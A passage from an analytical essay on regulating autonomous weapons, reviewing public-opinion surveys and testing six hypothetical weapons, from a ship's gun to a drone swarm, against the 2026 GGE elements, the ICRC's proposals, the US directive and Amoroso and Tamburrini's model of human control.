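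A newer experiment suggests that these results also hold outside the United States and in scenarios without terrorists. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was highest in China.

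In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. Autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military uses more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may think their country needs military AI because the technology is dangerous, a view people sometimes hold about nuclear weapons.

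### Where hypothetical cases mislead

A scenario can state how accurate a weapon is, but a real commander has to find out. If one drone misidentified its target in 2 per cent of strikes and another in 4 per cent, an army would need about 1,100 comparable strikes with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It would also have to establish who was hit in every strike, and wars rarely produce such evidence. The large shift in the Boko Haram experiment therefore shows how people respond to information they would seldom have in practice.

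Specifying a hypothetical weapon's accuracy can still help separate one objection from another, as with the imaginary machine that never makes a mistake. For testing a legal rule, it is better to specify what the commander knows, because a rule that works only when somebody tells her who is in the building will be of little use to her. The compendium's "uncertain" versions do this, for example when Alpha cannot confirm where civilians are on the middle floors.

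Most scenarios also describe a single attack. This suits existing law, which mostly regulates attacks one at a time, but a treaty can also affect how many of these weapons armies own. A strike might have a 1 per cent chance of killing one civilian, and a target important enough to make that risk proportionate. If the weapon is cheap and an army makes 5,000 such strikes, about 50 civilians will die, though every strike may have been lawful. Treaty drafters could change the number of munitions in a scenario from one to 5,000 and leave everything else the same. They would still have to estimate whether the new strikes would replace artillery fire or add to it, which no scenario can show.

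The choice of case can decide the answer before anyone applies a rule. Almost any requirement for human approval looks foolish if the case is a ship under missile attack, whereas a drone over a crowded market makes almost any autonomy look reckless. Opposing sides could reduce this problem by each contributing half of the cases and agreeing on the full list before discussing any verdicts. The choice of questions also affects the result. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest asking whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one. Someone who thinks a person must decide on every killing would object even if the answer were yes, but would have little opportunity to say so in an exercise limited to IHL.

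A rule can also be good even if it leads to the wrong result in some of these cases. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, although one can easily imagine a battle in which tear gas would save civilians whom the enemy was using as shields. One reason for the ban is that soldiers under attack might mistake tear gas for a deadlier chemical and retaliate with one. Likewise, a weapon that attacks soldiers in an empty desert may be harmless to civilians but still belong under a ban, if allowing it there would make the ban much harder to enforce elsewhere.

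Survey answers depend heavily on framing. Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected to the assumptions Horowitz had primed his respondents to make, and argued that their answers did not measure public conscience. Her 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, including most of the military personnel who took part, and that people who were unsure leaned towards caution. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that support varies with such primes, as one would expect if opposition depends on context.

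They are partly arguing about different things. Horowitz's experiments are good evidence that many people would accept these weapons under certain conditions, but not that those conditions hold. When a question describes no conditions, respondents have to supply their own. A better way to learn about conscience would probably be to give people the strongest arguments on both sides, let them discuss several cases for a day or two, and then ask what they think. Governments would still have to decide how much weight to give the answers, because the Martens clause does not mention surveys and no international court has declared a weapon unlawful because of one.

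## Six hypothetical weapons under the proposed rules

Six invented weapons, ranging from a naval gun that few governments object to, to a swarm that hunts armed men in a town, can show how much the main proposals differ in practice. Each weapon is tested against four sets of rules: the elements that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026, the two provisions that the ICRC wanted to add, the 2023 version of the American Directive 3000.09, and the varied levels of control that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose. No court or government has ruled on these weapons, so the verdicts are the author's own unless the text names a source.

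| Weapon | 2026 elements | ICRC's additions | American directive | Varied control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it | Allow | Allow | No senior review needed | Allows |
| 2. Munition that hunts air-defence radars for six hours over 100 km² of desert | Probably allow | Allow | Senior review | Forbids |
| 3. The same munition over a city | Probably forbid | Allow | Senior review | Forbids |
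| 4. Undersea drone that hunts warships for 30 days without contact | No clear answer | Probably allow | Senior review | Forbids |
| 5. Gun that fires at anyone who enters a closed border strip | Probably forbid in war, no clear answer in peacetime | Forbid | Senior review | Forbids |
| 6. Twenty small drones that attack armed men in a town, with one supervisor | Probably forbid | Forbid | Senior review | Forbids |

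The directive does not ban any type of weapon, so "senior review" means only that senior American officials must examine the weapon, and they may approve or reject it. American forces would also have to obey the law of war, which probably forbids sending the munition over the city. The ICRC's column covers only its two additions, and a weapon that passes them must still satisfy the elements.

The ship's gun is the only weapon that all four rules clearly accept. The rules differ most usefully over the radar-hunting munition, because only the elements give different answers for its use in the desert and in the city. The word "probably" appears so often under the elements because they require attackers to anticipate a weapon's effects but don't specify how accurately.

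### The ship's gun

The gun works much like Phalanx, and its crew switches it on only when they expect an attack. It fires for seconds at uncrewed objects close to its own ship, so there is little reason to object to it under the elements. The ICRC lists missiles among its examples of military objectives by nature. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a veto for this kind of defence and name Phalanx as an example.

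They also suggest special design rules for attacks too fast for people to follow. The display might colour incoming objects by how closely each resembles a known projectile. A sailor with time to check only two objects could then choose the doubtful ones. This would help only if the software could detect when its own match was poor.

Suppose the crew changes the settings so that the gun also fires at crewed aircraft. The elements could still allow this if the gun were far from civil air routes and the commander had good reason to think that no friendly aircraft were nearby. The directive might still exempt the gun from senior review, because an aircraft is equipment even when it has a crew.

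Whether a human veto is enough for this gun under varied control depends on which of Amoroso and Tamburrini's wordings one follows. Their summary accepts a veto for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, which would cover this gun. But their main text limits the exception to "exclusively defensive functions" and describes the accepted weapons as shields against incoming shells, rockets and missiles. Under this narrower wording, a person must at least approve each shot at an aircraft. The narrower wording seems better, because there is usually time to approve a shot at an aircraft.

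The ICRC's additions are also less clear when the gun fires at aircraft. An enemy fighter is a military objective by nature, and the gun's target profile represents the aircraft, not its pilot. However, the profile consists only of speed and course, which a friendly jet or a small civilian plane might match. The ICRC's text restricts use "to military objectives by nature" but does not specify whether the profile must exclude everything else. If it must, this verdict is reversed too.

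### The radar hunter over desert and city

The munition resembles Israel's Harpy. The manufacturer advertises nine hours of endurance for the newer version, so six hours is realistic. The desert area is a square 10 kilometres on a side, and nobody supervises the munition after launch.

A radar seeker can probably cover the whole square at once. The weapon waits for a radar to switch on, whereas the munition in the search-area model keeps encountering new vehicles as it flies. A longer mission is more dangerous mainly because the surroundings can change.

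The commander's photographs from that morning show no houses, camps or traffic in the square. She cannot be certain that the area will stay empty for six hours, but Singapore told the GGE that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to a United Nations transcript. With targets this distinctive, the elements probably allow the launch.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid the radar hunter. The closest weapon they discuss is Brimstone, a British missile that can search for vehicles inside a "kill box" marked out by its operator. Brimstone cannot loiter, so an operator who fires it into an empty box wastes the missile. They call this mode a borderline case but still oppose an exception for it, because the missile, not the operator, makes the targeting decision. The radar hunter has a weaker case for an exception because it loiters for hours. They would accept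 full autonomy only within limits of time and space so narrow that every targeting decision could reliably be traced to a person. The radar hunter's 100 square kilometres and six hours hardly meet that condition.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also use Brimstone's history as evidence. The original version worked only in its autonomous mode, which was incompatible with British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified missile that let a person select the target with a laser. This shows that even a military user may reject autonomy in an attack, but it is weaker evidence about attacks in an empty desert, because British forces in Afghanistan were fighting guerrillas who lived among civilians.

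If the mission lasted three days instead of six hours, the munition would have to land and keep listening, or the army would have to launch twelve in turn, because this type cannot fly that long. If the chance that civilians arrive and stay beside the radar is 1 per cent in any hour, the chance that they have done so is about 6 per cent after six hours and 52 per cent after three days. These figures are invented, but photographs taken on the first morning would clearly be poor evidence of whether civilians were there on the third night.

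The result under the elements therefore probably changes if one order covers all three days. It need not change if the commander launches twelve munitions in turn and, before each launch, looks at new photographs and decides again. The result depends on how long the weapon operates on one human decision, even if a munition is above the desert for the same 72 hours. The ICRC's additions allow both plans because they contain no time limit. Both plans still go to senior review under the directive, but the reviewers would have to ask whether a munition on the ground reliably stops listening on time.

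A city of the same size might have 10,000 people per square kilometre, or a million altogether. If the warhead endangers people within 30 metres, an average of 28 people would be in range, although walls would protect some of them. This average doesn't help the commander much, because the radar might be at the end of a runway or beside a school. Before launch, she would have to judge the attack acceptable at every place where the enemy might plausibly put the radar. She cannot do this, so the elements probably forbid the launch.

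The ICRC's additions would not prohibit the attack, because a military radar is military by nature even in a city. The ICRC separately wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, but neither of its two added paragraphs does so. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons already forbids using air-delivered incendiary weapons against military objectives within a concentration of civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite this as an example of a rule based on place, and negotiators could write a similar one for autonomous weapons.

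Better knowledge of the target can reverse the verdicts even if the munition stays in the city. Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds one radar at the edge of the airport, with nobody within 200 metres, and the commander programs the munition to attack only that radar. She has now determined the specific target. Under the GGE chair's explanation, the munition is therefore outside the definition of an autonomous weapon in this attack, and the directive would treat it as semi-autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini put munitions that lock on to a target chosen by a person at their highest level of human control. None of the four rules then prohibits the attack, though proportionality and precautions still apply. But if the radar is mobile and the munition waits six hours for it to transmit, the crew may drive the radar to a hospital before the munition strikes. Brazil had that kind of delay in mind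 when it asked for the exclusion from the definition to depend on time and circumstances as well.

### The undersea drone

Boeing designed Echo Voyager, the prototype behind the US Navy's Orca submarine drone, for voyages lasting months. No navy appears to have sent such a drone to hunt ships by itself, but 30 days at sea is technically plausible. At 3 knots, it would travel 2,160 nautical miles in 30 days, farther than from Newfoundland to Ireland. The owner must therefore confine it to an area, and the drone must be able to determine its position without surfacing.

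Suppose the drone patrols a stretch of deep ocean with little merchant traffic, and its target profile covers only warships. The difficulty under the elements is stopping it. The chair's final-week text asked for timely deactivation or neutralisation. A timer that disables the drone after 30 days might satisfy this, but if a ceasefire began at a random moment during the mission, the drone would keep searching for targets for another 15 days on average.

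Canada told the GGE that it did not regard the measures as "existing or cumulative obligations". A government that agreed could argue that strict limits on the drone's targets and area make up for the lack of any means to recall it. The ICRC considers every measure obligatory, but it pointed out that some contain the word "can", so users must be able to take the step and need not always take it. The drone's owner cannot recall it, so the drone probably fails on the ICRC's reading and may pass on Canada's. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional, and this case supports its concern.

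The drone probably passes the ICRC's two additions, because a warship is military by nature and its target profile does not represent people. But a neutral frigate is also military by nature and is not a lawful target, and the drone's sonar may not show which country a frigate belongs to.

Amoroso and Tamburrini specifically address the high seas. Even where there are no civilians, they require a person to approve an attack on a crewed target, so that somebody can check whether the crew has surrendered or can no longer fight, as might happen on a disabled warship full of wounded sailors.

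Letting the drone surface to get a person's approval reverses the verdict under the proposed rules, at least if that person also confirms that no civilian ships are nearby. If a 30-day hunt counted as loitering, the rules might instead require a person to choose the target from several. The drone could raise an antenna, send a photograph and a sonar recording, and wait. If the answer took ten minutes, a warship at 20 knots would have moved about 3.3 nautical miles, a distance a heavy torpedo could still cover. After half an hour, the ship would have moved 10 nautical miles, and the drone might have lost it. The radio signal could also reveal the drone to the enemy.

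It would be easier for the navy if the drone surfaced once a day so that a person could decide whether it should continue. Echo Voyager already has to surface every few days to run the generator that charges its batteries. With daily contact, the drone would keep hunting for half a day on average after a ceasefire, instead of 15 days. That could satisfy the elements on stopping the weapon, but not Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, because the drone, rather than a person, would still choose the ship.

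### The border gun

This gun fires at any person its sensors detect between two fences. During a war, the people who enter might include enemy infiltrators, but also defectors, refugees and a medic looking for a wounded soldier. Entering a closed strip does not make someone a combatant, so the elements probably forbid the gun unless its owner has very good reason to believe that only enemy fighters can get in and that none of them will be surrendering or wounded.

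The elements may not cover use in peacetime. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair summarised them as requiring control and human judgement to comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Bangladesh had wanted a wider reference to international law, partly because human rights obligations might also apply. Israel had objected that this could bring in obligations from other legal regimes.

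Existing law does not have the same gap. The ICRC thinks using such weapons in policing would probably violate human rights law, which allows force only as a last resort. Someone walking across a field at night is seldom an immediate threat to anyone's life, so a gun that shoots everyone would violate that standard almost every time it fired.

The ICRC's addition bans developing such a gun as well as using it. The elements are weaker on this point. Under an earlier draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair removed that paragraph on 3 September because some delegations would not accept "shall" and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without that paragraph, the elements do less to stop a government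 from buying the gun now and deciding later whether its use would be lawful.

If the gun must ask a soldier before each shot and has no automatic mode, all four verdicts change. The gun is no longer an autonomous weapon, so neither the elements nor the ICRC's ban covers it, though the ordinary law on shooting people still applies. The directive treats it as semi-autonomous and requires no senior review. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept human approval as the minimum level of control in a structured environment, and their example of a weapon in such an environment is South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun.

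Under these rules, the verdict on the gun depends on human approval, but that approval may not save anybody. If the soldier's orders are to approve every figure on the screen, the gun will kill the same people as before. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly address this by requiring that operators receive information they can understand, an explanation of what the machine suggests, and training against automation bias. A heat shape labeled "intruder" would not meet that requirement. A clear camera picture and a loudspeaker would be better, because the soldier could tell the person to stop and see how they responded. He would also need orders that let him refuse to fire.

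### Twenty drones in a town

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from Swarmer to coordinate attacks, mostly with three drones at a time, and that the company had tested it with up to 25. A swarm of twenty is therefore plausible, although picking out armed men in a town is much harder than coordinating flights.

Suppose 200 enemy fighters in the town carry rifles, and so do 50 police officers, guards and shopkeepers who are not taking part in the fighting. Even if the software recognises every rifle, one armed man in five is not a lawful target. If the drones choose among the armed men at random, twenty attacks would kill about four people the law protects, not counting bystanders. Better cameras would not prevent these deaths, because the people killed are armed.

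The supervisor can veto attacks but may not have time. If six drones each find someone in the same half minute and he needs 15 seconds to examine each picture, he can check only two. He also needs to know who each person is, which the picture may not show. The elements probably forbid the attack because nobody can adequately limit whom the drones will kill. The ICRC's addition forbids it more directly because the target profile represents people.

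Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, a person would have to choose each target in both the town and the swarm cases. Their demand that weapons be able to explain their decisions could exclude even more weapons. They wrote in 2019 that deep neural networks, the software behind most modern image recognition, were mostly unable to do this, and that weapons without this ability were incompatible with meaningful control. Taken literally, that might rule out a drone that needs a person's approval to attack but cannot explain why it identified an object as a rifle. The demand seems too strict if the supervisor can check the image and knows from tests how often the software is wrong.

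The directive's exemption for supervised defences does not apply because the drones are attacking. Senior officials would have to decide whether one person watching twenty drones exercises an "appropriate" level of human judgement, and the directive sets no ratio of people to drones.

Changing the targets from armed men to armoured troop carriers reverses the result only under the ICRC's additions, where the type of target decides the case. The results under the elements and varied control stay the same because the town is still full of people and there are still too many drones for the supervisor to keep up with. The danger to bystanders might even increase, since a charge that destroys an armoured vehicle is usually larger than one meant for a single person.

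The ICRC's rule also becomes unclear if the enemy drives pickup trucks with machine guns bolted to the back, as fighters in Libya and Syria often did. A treaty would have to define whether a civilian truck fitted with a military gun is a military objective by nature, and the drones would have to distinguish a machine gun from a load of pipes.

A commander might also avoid the ICRC's ban without changing the targets to vehicles. Suppose the supervisor watches eight fighters enter a courtyard and orders the drones to attack those eight. Under the chair's explanation in the United Nations transcript, the attackers have determined a specific group, so the drones fall outside the definition for this attack. The ICRC's ban does not apply either, because it covers only weapons that meet the definition.

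Amoroso and Tamburrini reach a similar result for a salvo of missiles that a person fires at a particular line of tanks. The missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as the highest level of human control because the person chose that line. Eight men are harder to track than a line of tanks, because they can scatter, drop their rifles and mix with the residents. If a drone loses one of them and attacks someone who looks similar, it has selected a new target that the supervisor never saw. Negotiators who want to keep the exclusion for groups would need to say what a drone must do when it loses sight of a person it is tracking.
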